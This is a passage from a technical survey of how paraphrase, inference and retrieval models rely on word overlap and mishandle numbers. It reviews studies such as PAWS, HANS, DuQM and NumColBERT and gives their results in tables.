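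Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. The researchers also proved, for a simplified two-layer network, that when two features are equally predictive, a nonlinear network favours the more available one, while a linear network favours neither. This limits what the two-feature classifier can explain, because it is linear and relies on overlap only when it hasn't been trained for long enough. A deep network may still rely on overlap when training is complete. Puli and colleagues' linear model did keep its shortcut, probably because it could memorise exceptions using the noise columns in its data, which Hermann's data lacked.

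Repeating a feature is one way to make it more available, and word overlap repeats across a sentence. If two twenty-word questions differ only in a number, nineteen words are evidence of a match and one is evidence against it. However, Hermann and colleagues did not test text, and later work suggests that availability is hard to isolate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose when the shortcut became more predictive. The measure could also miss a shortcut that a network learned later than another one.

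### Models that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that repeated training runs can produce models with different weaknesses, which suggests that simplicity and availability alone don't determine those weaknesses. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

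Researchers pretrained BERT five times from different random seeds and fine-tuned each version twenty times for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a sentence that follows from another tends to share many words with it. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which this pattern no longer holds. Scores on the standard test barely predicted which models would do well on HANS, with a rank correlation of 0.07. For two versions of another test aimed at word overlap, the correlations with the standard score were 0.08 and −0.07.

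The architecture, data and labels were the same throughout, so they do not fully determine how much a model relies on overlap. A bias towards easy features could still raise the average reliance, with individual models varying around it by chance. A result from one trained model may therefore not hold for another trained in the same way.

### Contrastive training

When a dense retriever learns by contrastive training, any feature that separates the right answer from the wrong ones is often enough. A common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, is

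−ln [exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ))],

where s₊ is the similarity between the query and the right answer, each s₋ is its similarity to a wrong one, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose a model measures only word overlap, and gives the right answer a similarity of 0.6 and 127 random wrong answers a similarity of 0. With τ = 0.05, the loss is 0.0008, so there is almost nothing left to learn. If one of the wrong answers shares as many words with the query as the right one does, the loss rises to 0.69. The model can then reduce it only by using something other than overlap.

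*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, under certain assumptions about the data, an encoder that ignores a given feature can reach the same minimum loss as one that represents it. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the vectors reflect word order or numbers. The researchers also trained 33 encoders on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse.

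Harder negatives reversed the pattern, improving shape and texture but worsening colour. According to the theory, this happens because a feature shared by all the right and wrong answers can't separate them, so the best solution discards it. For text, this suggests that training a retriever only against wrong answers with the same words as the query could teach it to ignore overlap even where it is useful. This is still a prediction, since the experiments used images.

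### Varying the share of shortcut questions

In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021), Lai, Zhang and colleagues tested some of these ideas on text, using models that had to find the answer to a question in a passage. The researchers made two versions of each item, one that a model could solve by a shortcut and one that required it to recognise a paraphrase.

One of their two datasets used word overlap as the shortcut. In the easy version, the passage contained a sentence with the answer and at least 75% of the question's content words, as well as a paraphrase of that sentence. The hard version kept only the paraphrase, which contained at most 25% of those words. The other dataset used the type of answer as the shortcut. For example, if the passage for a "when" question mentioned only one date, a model could simply pick that date.

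The researchers trained BERT and an older model, BiDAF, on data containing between 0% and 90% easy questions. In all four combinations of model and dataset, performance on hard questions fell substantially as the share of easy ones rose. On the answer-type dataset, BiDAF's F1 score on hard questions, which measures how well the predicted answer's words match the correct ones, fell from 69% to 55%. Performance on easy questions changed much less.

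In separate training runs, the shortcuts were easier to learn. On the answer-type dataset, BERT reached a score of 90% on its training questions after 250 steps when they were all easy, meaning a shortcut could answer them, and after 350 when they were all hard. To reach 91%, it needed 96 units of its last hidden layer for the easy questions and 384 for the hard ones. When the training data mixed the two kinds, scores on easy questions rose first. The gap between easy and hard scores usually stopped growing or narrowed later if only 10% of the questions were easy, but it generally stayed wide if 90% were.

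This fits the idea of gradient starvation, but some of the drop may simply be due to having fewer hard questions to learn from, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The training set stayed the same size, so at 90% easy questions, BiDAF had only about 630 hard ones to learn from instead of 6,306. The easy and hard versions were also not perfectly distinct, since six of the 36 answerable hard questions checked did not require the paraphrase.

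### Where the bias enters

Researchers disagree about which part of training is mainly responsible. One possible cause is labelled data such as Quora's, in which questions that share more words are also more likely to share a meaning. Lai's results are the most direct evidence for this in text, but the correlation can't be the whole explanation, because classifiers also relied on a shortcut in the artificial data of Nagarajan and colleagues and Puli and colleagues, even though a reliable feature fully determined every label.

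The choice of negatives matters for models that learn by comparing candidate texts. If this choice is the main cause of the reliance on overlap, a retriever trained against random texts should rely on overlap more than one trained against BM25 results, which already share words with the query. Robinson and colleagues' experiments on images make this plausible. The training objective is a third possible cause, supported by the proof that equal margins would remove the shortcut without changing the data.

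Pretraining affects how much a model relies on word overlap. D'Amour and colleagues found systematic differences between BERT models that started from different pretraining seeds, even after identical fine-tuning. The experiment does not show whether pretraining creates the tendency or reduces one that fine-tuning would otherwise produce. Looking for a single faulty layer may not settle the question either. In image networks, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly by losing the core one.

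## Experiments on pairs of similarly worded questions

Studies with artificial data suggest that a trained model could easily learn to rely on word overlap. To test whether question-matching models do this, researchers give them pairs of real or realistic sentences that share nearly all their words and check whether the models' answers depend on meaning or on overlap.

### Same words in Quora Question Pairs

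In Quora Question Pairs, about 80% of the roughly 1,000 pairs with exactly the same words are paraphrases, so a model can usually classify these pairs correctly from shared words alone. Only about 200 are not paraphrases, or one in every 2,000 pairs in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues explain that most of Quora's non-paraphrase pairs are related questions, and few of them have high word overlap. Non-paraphrases with identical words are too rare to teach a model that word order matters, and too rare in the test data to noticeably lower its score if it ignores word order.

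### How PAWS was built

PAWS, short for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling, supplies many more such pairs. A program turns a sentence into a template by labelling each word with its part of speech and marking the names of people, places and organisations. The template might have a slot for one place name after "from" and another after "to". The program refills the slots with the sentence's own words, putting each word only where its label fits, and uses a language model to find the most natural result. Only about 3% of the candidates were good enough to use.

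Annotators then corrected or rejected ungrammatical sentences, and five people judged whether each pair had the same meaning. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least four of them agreed. One pair they dropped asked why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and why 21st-century music is so different from 20th-century music. Only three of the five annotators considered these different questions.

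Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so the researchers used back-translation to get more paraphrases. They machine-translated sentences into German and back into English, and kept results with nearly the same words as the original, often in a different order. About 95% of these pairs were paraphrases. The method worked poorly on Quora questions, so the researchers applied it only to Wikipedia sentences. All 12,665 pairs in the Quora part of PAWS therefore come from word swaps, and 31.3% of them are paraphrases.

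Among naturally occurring Quora pairs with the same words, 80% are paraphrases. The share is lower among pairs made by swapping words, partly because of how the researchers selected the swaps. For variety, they removed 99% of the swaps that only reordered a list, such as "A and B" to "B and A", most of which would have been paraphrases.

### What BERT learned from Quora and from PAWS

Zhang and colleagues trained several models on Quora's labels and tested them on 677 PAWS questions. They then added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data and tested the models again.

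| Model | Quora test | PAWS questions, trained on Quora only | PAWS questions, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

If the 677 test pairs have the same balance as the full set, a classifier that always answered "same" would score 31.3%, and one that always answered "different" would score about 69%. BERT's 33.5% is worse than random guessing and only about 15 pairs better than always answering "same". This fits the researchers' observation that models trained on Quora call almost any pair with high overlap a paraphrase.

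Zhang and colleagues also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model's scores separate paraphrases from other pairs across all thresholds. Random scores would give about 31%, the share of pairs that are paraphrases. BERT's result was 35.1%, so the threshold for accepting a match was not the main problem. After training on PAWS pairs, its result rose to 83.1%.

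BERT's accuracy on Quora stayed at 90.5% after the extra training. BERT could evidently use word order, but Quora's data had rarely required it. The bag-of-words model learned almost nothing from the same pairs, because swapping words leaves the counts of single words unchanged. The model also counted pairs of neighbouring words, which do change, but this hardly helped. Three other networks improved to between 58% and 67%, still below the score for always answering "different".

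The same program produced the swaps for both training and testing, so BERT's 85% may partly come from having learned that program's methods. Results from DIIN, a smaller network that did nearly as well as BERT, give some evidence of broader learning. Adding PAWS questions to DIIN's training data raised its area under the curve on PAWS's Wikipedia sentences from 46.0% to 70.5%. Adding Wikipedia pairs instead raised it to 92.9%, so only part of what DIIN learned from the questions carried over to the Wikipedia sentences.

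### HANS and its three rules of thumb

HANS applies the same idea to natural language inference, the task of determining whether the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another (entailment). *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) builds the test around three simple rules that a model might use to answer "yes".

| Rule | The model assumes that a sentence entails... | Example where this is wrong |
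|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, favors the lexical overlap rule, which assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. In MNLI, 2,158 pairs support the rule and 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these pairs by detecting "not" and still apply the overlap rule to other pairs.

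For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it doesn't, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose words that made every combination plausible, so a model can't find the answer by rejecting unlikely events. For example, a doctor can pay an actor as easily as an actor can pay a doctor.

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the correct answer was "yes".

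| Rule tested | Accuracy when the first sentence entails the second | Accuracy when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The results by class show that BERT answered "yes" nearly every time, so the 55% average of these figures does not mean it was guessing. When the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, BERT got none of the non-entailed pairs right. It did better on some other patterns, getting 39% right on sentences such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor".

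People also find the sentences hard, but their errors follow a different pattern. Crowd workers were right 75% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 77% when it was "no". Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, because earlier work had found that BERT could handle grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100%. But in another experiment they left out pairs in which a passive sentence entails its active version, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". BERT then got every such pair wrong. It had still trained on many passive sentences with the answer "no", and may have learned a new shortcut from them.

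### One change at a time in real search questions

The pairs in HANS and the swapped questions in PAWS are artificial, and people might never ask such things. *DuQM* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used real Chinese questions from a search engine's log. The researchers made one controlled change to most of them and kept the result only if a user had also typed it. Language experts then labelled the 10,121 pairs. The researchers tested BERT and five closely related models, all fine-tuned on LCQMC, a large set of Chinese question pairs in a similar style.

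All six models scored between 87% and 88% on the LCQMC test set and between 67% and 74% on DuQM. The overall DuQM score is hard to interpret, since a classifier that always answered "different" would score 72%. The results for individual changes are more informative. The examples below are translations.

| Change | Example | Correct answer | Accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swap | can I eat fish with egg / can I eat egg with fish | Same | 92.5–98.0% |
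| Meaning-changing swap | Beijing to Shanghai flights / Shanghai to Beijing flights | Different | 14.5–52.0% |
| Inserted adverb | why burp / why always burp | Different | 3.1–5.8% |
| Inserted noun | how to fry eggs / how to fry egg noodles | Different | 37.3–45.4% |
| Replaced numeral | is blood pressure 130/100 high / is blood pressure 120/100 high | Different | 83.2–91.9% |
| Replaced place name | Shanxi spring festival customs / Shaanxi spring festival customs | Different | 94.5–96.0% |
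| Noun replaced by another noun | US green card application / US visa application | Different | 86.6–89.4% |
| Noun replaced by a synonym | benefits of Chinese gooseberry / benefits of kiwi | Same | 51.1–71.6% |

The swaps are the clearest sign of a shortcut. The models usually answered "same" when a swap was harmless, as with fish and egg, but they often did so when it changed the meaning, as with Beijing and Shanghai. A model that ignored word order would answer "same" equally often for both kinds of swap. BERT came close, answering "same" to 97.3% of the harmless swaps and 85.5% of the meaning-changing ones, so word order had only a small effect on its answers. RoBERTa-large, one of the two larger models, did better but still answered "same" to 48% of the meaning-changing swaps.

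The results for numerals fit this explanation less well. Changing one number leaves nearly all the words the same, so a model that answered "same" to any pair with high overlap would also fail on these pairs, but all six models usually detected the change.

One possible explanation is that the models rely on words in one question that are missing from the other. When one number or name replaces another, each question contains such a word. After an insertion, only the longer question does, and after a swap, neither does. This would account for much of the table, but the kind of word also matters. The models detected inserted nouns far more often than inserted adverbs, and the four smaller models caught only 16% to 24% of cases in which one adverb replaced another. They may have learned that adverbs rarely change the answer to a question. This is often true. For example, a page about why people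 burp might also satisfy someone who asks why they always burp.

The high score on numerals also doesn't prove that the models understand numbers. In all 1,116 of these pairs the number changes and the correct answer is "different", so treating every change of number as a change of meaning would score 100%. There are no pairs in which only the form of the number changes, as from "3 hours" to "three hours". For nouns, the synonyms provide such a comparison. BERT answered "different" to 87% of the pairs in which a new noun changed the meaning, but also to 49% of those in which the new noun was a synonym. Some of its success with nouns must come from rejecting unfamiliar pairings, and the same could be true of numbers. These models also read both questions together, so we can't tell from this result whether separate embeddings would preserve the difference between 130 and 120.

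### When few words match

Tests such as PAWS and HANS include only pairs with high overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, examined the whole range of overlap. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI, another collection of inference pairs, sorting the SNLI pairs by the share of the second sentence's words that also occur in the first.

| Share of words found in the first sentence | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on other pairs |
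|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Above 0% but under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

The strong bias towards "yes" appeared only when the first sentence contained every word of the second. A single missing word often removed the bias, and accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 13% to 83%. This resembles the pattern in DuQM, where models did well when a replacement left an unmatched word and badly when an insertion or swap left none. The two studies used different tasks and languages, so this only indirectly supports the idea that models respond to unmatched words.

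At low overlap, BERT makes the opposite error and wrongly rejects many entailed pairs, which Rajaee and colleagues call reverse bias. RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, had a milder reverse bias, correctly classifying 68.6% of entailed pairs in the lowest overlap bin above zero. In question matching, reverse bias would mean missing true paraphrases that use different words. A remedy that only stopped models from treating high overlap as evidence of a match would not fix this.

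Some of the decline may reflect harder examples. Recognising that "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside" requires some knowledge of couples and grass, whereas matching a sentence to a shortened copy of itself requires much less. Rajaee and colleagues also warn that SNLI contains some noisy examples, especially in the groups with unusual combinations of overlap and label.

They also tested whether the bias comes from pretraining. Without any fine-tuning, they had BERT fill a blank between the two sentences with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Its accuracy on HANS was 57.5% for entailed pairs and 53.1% for the others, which shows little bias. After fine-tuning in the 32-example condition, its accuracy was 98.3% for entailed pairs and 3.3% for the others. Selecting training examples evenly across levels of overlap reduced this gap in most cases, though the results varied widely between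 runs.

The researchers conclude that the bias arises in fine-tuning. This is plausible, but before fine-tuning, the model could hardly do the task. Its accuracy on MNLI was 42%, while guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. It might already have had a tendency to use overlap that became visible only once it had learned the task. The speed of the change suggests that pretraining had at least made overlap easy to use.

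### Large language models

Large language models can compare two sentences when instructed to, without fine-tuning on labelled pairs. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight such models on samples from HANS. GPT-4 correctly rejected all the non-entailed pairs in the lexical overlap group, compared with 16% for BERT. It still wrongly accepted about a quarter of the non-entailed pairs in the subsequence group and about a fifth in the constituent group. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 performed close to BERT's level.

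Adding examples to the prompt sometimes lowered accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs. With three ordinary examples from MNLI, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, and the largest Llama 2's fell from 40.7% to 3.6%. Something similar happened when BERT was trained on a few examples. But GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, and the smallest Llama 2's rose from 40.0% to 75.3%.

Fine-tuning can lead even models much larger than BERT to do well on MNLI but poorly on HANS pairs that are not entailed. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on a small part of MNLI. Both scored at least 92% on MNLI's test but got fewer than half of the non-entailed HANS pairs right.

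| Model | How it learned or received the task | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | Fine-tuned on MNLI | 97% | 12% |
| Llama 2 13B (Yuan and colleagues) | Instruction only | 98% | 16% |
| GPT-4 (Yuan and colleagues) | Instruction only | 96% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Gao and colleagues) | Fine-tuned on part of MNLI | 99.9% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Gao and colleagues) | Fine-tuned on part of MNLI | 99% | 45% |

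*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training still scores 84.6% on MNLI and averages 9.5% on non-entailed pairs with overlapping words, with large differences between runs.

The gap on paraphrases has also narrowed for some models. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored 73.7% on Quora pairs and 64.2% on PAWS, a drop of 9.5 points, compared with 57 for BERT, but Gemini Pro fell from 75.9% to 47.4%. *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025) reports that the best scores for compact open models without fine-tuning were 69% on PAWS in Spanish, 71% in Catalan and 68% in Galician. If these versions have the same share of paraphrases as PAWS's Wikipedia part, always answering "different" would score about 56%, so even the best models were only about 12 to 15 points ahead.

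*LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025) reports a similar result on Chinese and Japanese sentence pairs about whether an action is complete, some of which have high word overlap. On the Chinese pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right for 92.6% of those where one sentence entails the other, but for only 13.5% of the rest. Since only some of the pairs overlap heavily, the gap could also come from a general tendency to answer "yes". GPT-4 scored 80.6% overall in Chinese, and Claude 3.5 did over 10% better.

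The shortcut is well documented in small models up to 2026, including recent ones after ordinary fine-tuning, while GPT-4 had overcome its simplest form by 2024. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which would probably do even better. But such models may be impractical for a search system that has to score thousands of candidates for every query, so the weaknesses of small models still matter.

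### From pairs to rankings

Pair tests isolate a model's sensitivity to one kind of difference. If a model treats word swaps that preserve meaning differently from swaps that change it, word counts can't be the cause, because they are the same in both cases. The tests don't measure how often users would encounter such pairs. PAWS and HANS include many of them by design, whereas in Quora's data only one in every 2,000 pairs is a non-matching pair with identical words.

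Ranking also uses scores differently from pair classification. Suppose the query is "Flights from New York to Florida", and a model gives 0.95 to "Flights to Florida from NYC" and 0.90 to "Flights from Florida to New York". With a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts both and gets one of the two pairs wrong, but it still ranks the correct question first. If the two scores were swapped, its accuracy on the pairs would be the same, but the wrong question would rank first.

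The size of the collection also matters. A model that wrongly accepted one in 10,000 unrelated questions would look almost perfect on a test with a few thousand pairs, but it would produce about 1,000 false matches per query in a collection of ten million questions.

BERT's results on these tests also don't apply directly to dense retrievers. BERT processed both sentences together, whereas a dense retriever compares only their vectors and can't recover a detail that the vectors leave out, such as which city comes first.

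## Experiments on numbers in queries and documents

A text's vector may also fail to preserve numbers. "Blood pressure is 120/80" and "blood pressure is 180/110" have almost the same wording, but the first reading is normal and the second is dangerous.

### Why numbers are a special case

The spelling of a number gives little indication of its size. The numbers 999 and 1,000 differ by one but have no digits in common, while 1,000 and 7,000 share three of their four digits. Many models also break numbers up, because a tokeniser works from a fixed list of character strings and splits anything that is not on the list. *Dense Retrieval with Quantity Comparison Intent* (Agrawal, K M and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "256", which can become "25" and "6". The model then has to reconstruct the quantity from pieces that are different numbers on their own.

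The same quantity can also take several forms, such as 8% and 0.08, 6k and 6,000, or 2 kilometres and 2,000 metres. A method that compares strings will treat these as different.

Whether a shared number indicates a good match depends on its role. In a search for a "2-way 6 amp switch", the 2 has to match exactly. A phone with a 12-hour battery would satisfy someone who asked for 10 hours, but a shirt that costs exactly 20 dollars does not satisfy a search for shirts under 20 dollars. Unrelated sums, like those about the train and the apples, both use 240 only by coincidence.

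### A test of 13 embedding models

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested whether embedding models can use numbers to choose between two answers. They started with 4,966 questions about financial data and kept 545 that contained one number and a "greater than" or "less than" condition. A language model wrote reversed versions, swapping "above" and "below", and the researchers assembled 1,000 questions, half with each condition. The language model then wrote two answers to each question that differed only in the number. For "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", the answers were "Stock ABC has a P/E of 220" and "Stock ABC has a P/E of 180". An embedding model passed if its vector for the question was closer to the vector for the correct answer, so guessing would score 50%.

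The researchers repeated the test with 17 other number formats. Across all 18 versions, the 13 models averaged 54%. Those built on large language models averaged about 56%, and smaller encoders such as RoBERTa about 51%. On the original version, with whole numbers from 1 to 999, the overall average was 51.9%. Only three of the 13 models scored above 52.6%, which guessing would exceed about one time in twenty on a test of 1,000 questions.

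| Number format | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tenths | 0.8 | 61.6% |
| Percentages | 8% | 59.7% |
| Hundredths | 0.08 | 58.3% |
| One-digit integers | 8 | 55.9% |
| Two-digit integers | 77 | 52.5% |
| Numbers with two decimal places | 8.67 | 51.1% |
| Round thousands | 8000 | 50.5% |
| Four-digit integers with a comma | 3,035 | 50.5% |
| Four-digit integers | 3035 | 50.0% |

NV-Embed-v2 had the best single result, 74.2% on tenths. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall as the number of significant digits rose, and they suspect that the way tokenisers split numbers is partly responsible. The digit count doesn't fully explain the results, because accuracy was close to chance on numbers like 8000, which has one significant digit, as 0.8 does. Tokenisation doesn't fully explain them either, since writing numbers as words, which tokenisers split into more familiar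 pieces, raised most models' scores by three points at most.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Deng and colleagues give separate results for the two conditions, which help to explain the low averages. The model gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct was right on 67% of the "above" questions and 35% of the "below" questions. Since the correct answer to a "below" question is always the smaller number, the model chose the larger number on 67% of "above" questions and 65% of "below" questions. The condition in the question barely affected its tendency to choose the larger number. Ten other models also did better on "above" questions.

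This test measures whether a model overlooks a difference in numbers, since the two answers are otherwise identical. A model could represent 220 and 180 differently and still fail because cosine similarity doesn't reflect which of them is above 200, so failure doesn't show that the vectors contain no information about numbers. Detecting a changed number is easier, and the models tested on DuQM's numeral pairs usually did so, although they also had the advantage of processing both questions together.

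The surrounding words seem to make the problem worse. When Deng and colleagues put consecutive numbers into the same sentence about a shareholder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B produced almost identical vectors, much more alike than those for the bare numbers. The researchers connect this to what Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries*, call the granularity dilemma, a conflict between capturing a text's overall meaning and preserving its details. When Deng and colleagues removed the context and used questions such as "Which number is above 200?", the models built on large language models improved, but none scored above about 57%, and most of the smaller encoders didn't improve.

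### When shared digits raise the score

A direct test of the opposite error would take two unrelated questions that share a number, change the number in one, and measure how much their similarity falls. Such experiments appear to be scarce. The closest evidence comes from *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026), which studied numbers and measurements without surrounding text.

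One experiment used 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. It compared every pair by embedding similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one string into the other, and numerical difference. In 19 of 24 models, embedding similarity followed similarity in spelling more closely than closeness in value. For Google's EmbeddingGemma, the rank correlation was 0.52 with spelling and 0.03 with value. Seven of the models, including EmbeddingGemma, split numbers into single digits, and all seven showed the same pattern, so splitting numbers into irregular fragments such as "25" and "6" can't be the only cause.

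Measurements with units gave similar results. Two widely used models placed 2.5 metres closer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, presumably because of the shared ".5". In tests of which of two measurements was closer to a third, the 24 models were right 68% of the time on average, and the best reached 75%. The researchers also checked whether the vectors contained better information that cosine similarity did not use. Training a simple linear model on the differences between vectors raised the average rank correlation with the true distances only from 0.33 to 0.36.

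These results make it plausible that a shared number could make the embeddings of unrelated texts more similar, but they don't show by how much. The other words in a full question also affect its embedding, and the experiment with the shareholder sentences suggests that they may have much more influence than the number. An embedding model might therefore be less likely than BM25 to rank the apples above the cyclist, but tests of bare numbers can't settle this.

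### Scoring text and quantities separately

A retrieval system can account for numbers by extracting them and comparing them arithmetically. Almasian, Bruseva and Gertz (2024) built an early such system in *Numbers Matter! Bringing Quantity-awareness to Retrieval Systems*. Its quantity extractor extracts values and units from every sentence in the collection and stores them in a standard form, so that "$300 million" becomes 300,000,000 dollars. It also splits the query into search terms, a value, a unit and a condition, which can be "equal to", "less than" or "greater than".

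For the query "headphones with over 50 hours of playback", each quantity in a sentence scores zero if its unit is not hours or its value is not above 50. Otherwise, its score is the query's value divided by the sentence's value, so 60 hours scores 50/60, or 0.83, and 100 hours scores 0.50. (The paper's printed formula has the inequality signs reversed, apparently by mistake.) For "less than", the score is the sentence's value divided by the query's value. For "equal to", the score is exp(−|difference|), which is 1 when the values match and 0.37 when they differ by one.

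The system averages these scores over all the quantities in the sentence and adds the result to an ordinary text score scaled to a maximum of 1. If the sentence about 60 hours also mentions a price, its quantity score drops by half, to 0.42.

The researchers combined this method with several retrievers, including ColBERT. Unlike the dense retrievers described so far, ColBERT keeps a separate vector for every token. For each query token, it finds the highest dot product with any token in the document, then adds up these maximums. This is called late interaction.

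The experiments used two new collections of sentences, FinQuant from news articles (420 queries) and MedQuant from medical records (210 queries). Adding the quantity score raised ColBERT's nDCG@10 from 0.27 to 0.56 on FinQuant and from 0.24 to 0.37 on MedQuant. Search time rose only from 36 to 42 milliseconds per query, because the system re-scored just ColBERT's best candidates. With BM25, where it scored the whole ranking, the time rose from 9 to 311 milliseconds.

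The gains may be somewhat overstated. Annotators chose the correct sentences from lists built with the system's own extractor, so a relevant sentence could not count as correct if the extractor had missed its quantity. The extractor also made more errors on medical text, which may partly explain the smaller gain there.

Scoring text and quantities separately can also create false matches. For the query "iPhone XR below €200", the system can give a high score to a sentence that prices the iPhone XR at €236.50 and a Samsung phone at €132. The sentence mentions the right phone and a price below €200, but that price is for the Samsung phone.

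Exact comparison can also be too strict. Agrawal and colleagues tested the same method on data from an online shop, where customers who specify a value usually accept something close to it. Adding the quantity score to ColBERT lowered its nDCG@10 slightly, from 0.26 to 0.25. Their own system, DeepQuant, replaces each number with a single token that encodes its leading digits and its power of ten, then uses trained networks to compare quantities. It still scores text and numbers separately, but learns how much weight to give each score for a given query. DeepQuant reached 0.29 on the shop data.

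### NumColBERT

Fujimaki and Kato (2026), in *NumColBERT*, tried to get similar results without an extractor at search time or a separate number score. They kept ColBERT's document index and scoring formula and changed only the query encoding and the training.

In ordinary ColBERT, a number is only one or two of a query's tokens, so good matches on the other words can outweigh a poor match on the number. Suppose a query has nine words and one number. Sentence A has the right number and scores 0.90 on every token, for a total of 9.00. Sentence B has the wrong number and scores 0.70 on it, but its wording is slightly closer, scoring 0.93 on each of the nine words. Its total is 9.07, so it ranks first.

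NumColBERT uses a small network to detect which query tokens belong to a numerical condition. A second network, the gate, multiplies the vectors of those tokens by a factor between zero and the number of tokens in the query. With a factor of 3, sentence A scores 10.80 and sentence B scores 10.47, so A correctly ranks above B.

The gate only helps if the right number already scores higher than the wrong one. This is difficult to achieve with a dot product, because the vector for 50 in "over 50" has to match 51 and 900 well but 49 badly. The vector for 50 depends on the words around it, including "over". Because the system never compares the values arithmetically, training has to move that vector towards those of suitable numbers.

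Part of this training uses a numerical contrastive loss, a version of the InfoNCE loss in which a query can have several right answers. It compares each positive sentence with the whole training batch and averages the results. The only part of the query used to calculate similarity is its number. The similarity is the highest dot product between the average vector of the number's tokens and the vector of any token in the sentence, so matches on the query's other words can't reduce the loss.

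The researchers tried several definitions of a positive sentence for the contrastive loss. Counting every sentence with the right unit as positive, whatever its value, gave the best result on FinQuant, an nDCG@10 of 0.592. Also requiring a suitable value gave 0.581, though the difference was not statistically significant. The score was 0.522 without the contrastive loss and 0.545 without the gate. The loss clearly helps, but perhaps mostly by teaching the model to match units. The model may learn to compare values from its main training objective, which rewards it for ranking sentences that meet the whole condition above those that don't.

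| System | FinQuant, nDCG@10 | MedQuant, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| BM25, removing results that violate the condition | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ColBERT | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| ColBERT with a separate quantity score | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| ColBERT, fine-tuned on quantity queries by Fujimaki and Kato | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| DeepQuant | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| NumColBERT | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Much of NumColBERT's improvement over ordinary ColBERT came from fine-tuning on suitable examples. The gate and extra losses added 0.09 on FinQuant and 0.06 on MedQuant. NumColBERT was still weaker than DeepQuant on "less than" queries. With compressed indexes, it took 78 to 90 milliseconds per query, compared with 66 to 71 for ColBERT.

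Training on numbers also made ordinary search worse. On MS MARCO, ColBERT's mean reciprocal rank was 0.376, while NumColBERT's was 0.268 after fine-tuning only on FinQuant. Training on both collections raised NumColBERT's score to 0.356 and hardly changed its result on FinQuant.

Fujimaki and Kato expect the gate to reduce the influence of incidental numbers such as dates and model numbers, but report no separate test of this. If the detector works as intended, it should ignore the 11 in "iPhone 11 under $500", and the gate would leave that token's weight unchanged. FinQuant and MedQuant can't be used to test this, because all their queries contain a numerical condition that matters.

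### Which method reduces which error

| Method | Overlooked differences between numbers | False matches caused by a shared number |
|---|---|---|
| Exact token match | Fewer where the exact number matters | More where the match is accidental |
| Replacing numbers with a placeholder | More, since all numbers become the same | None from specific values |
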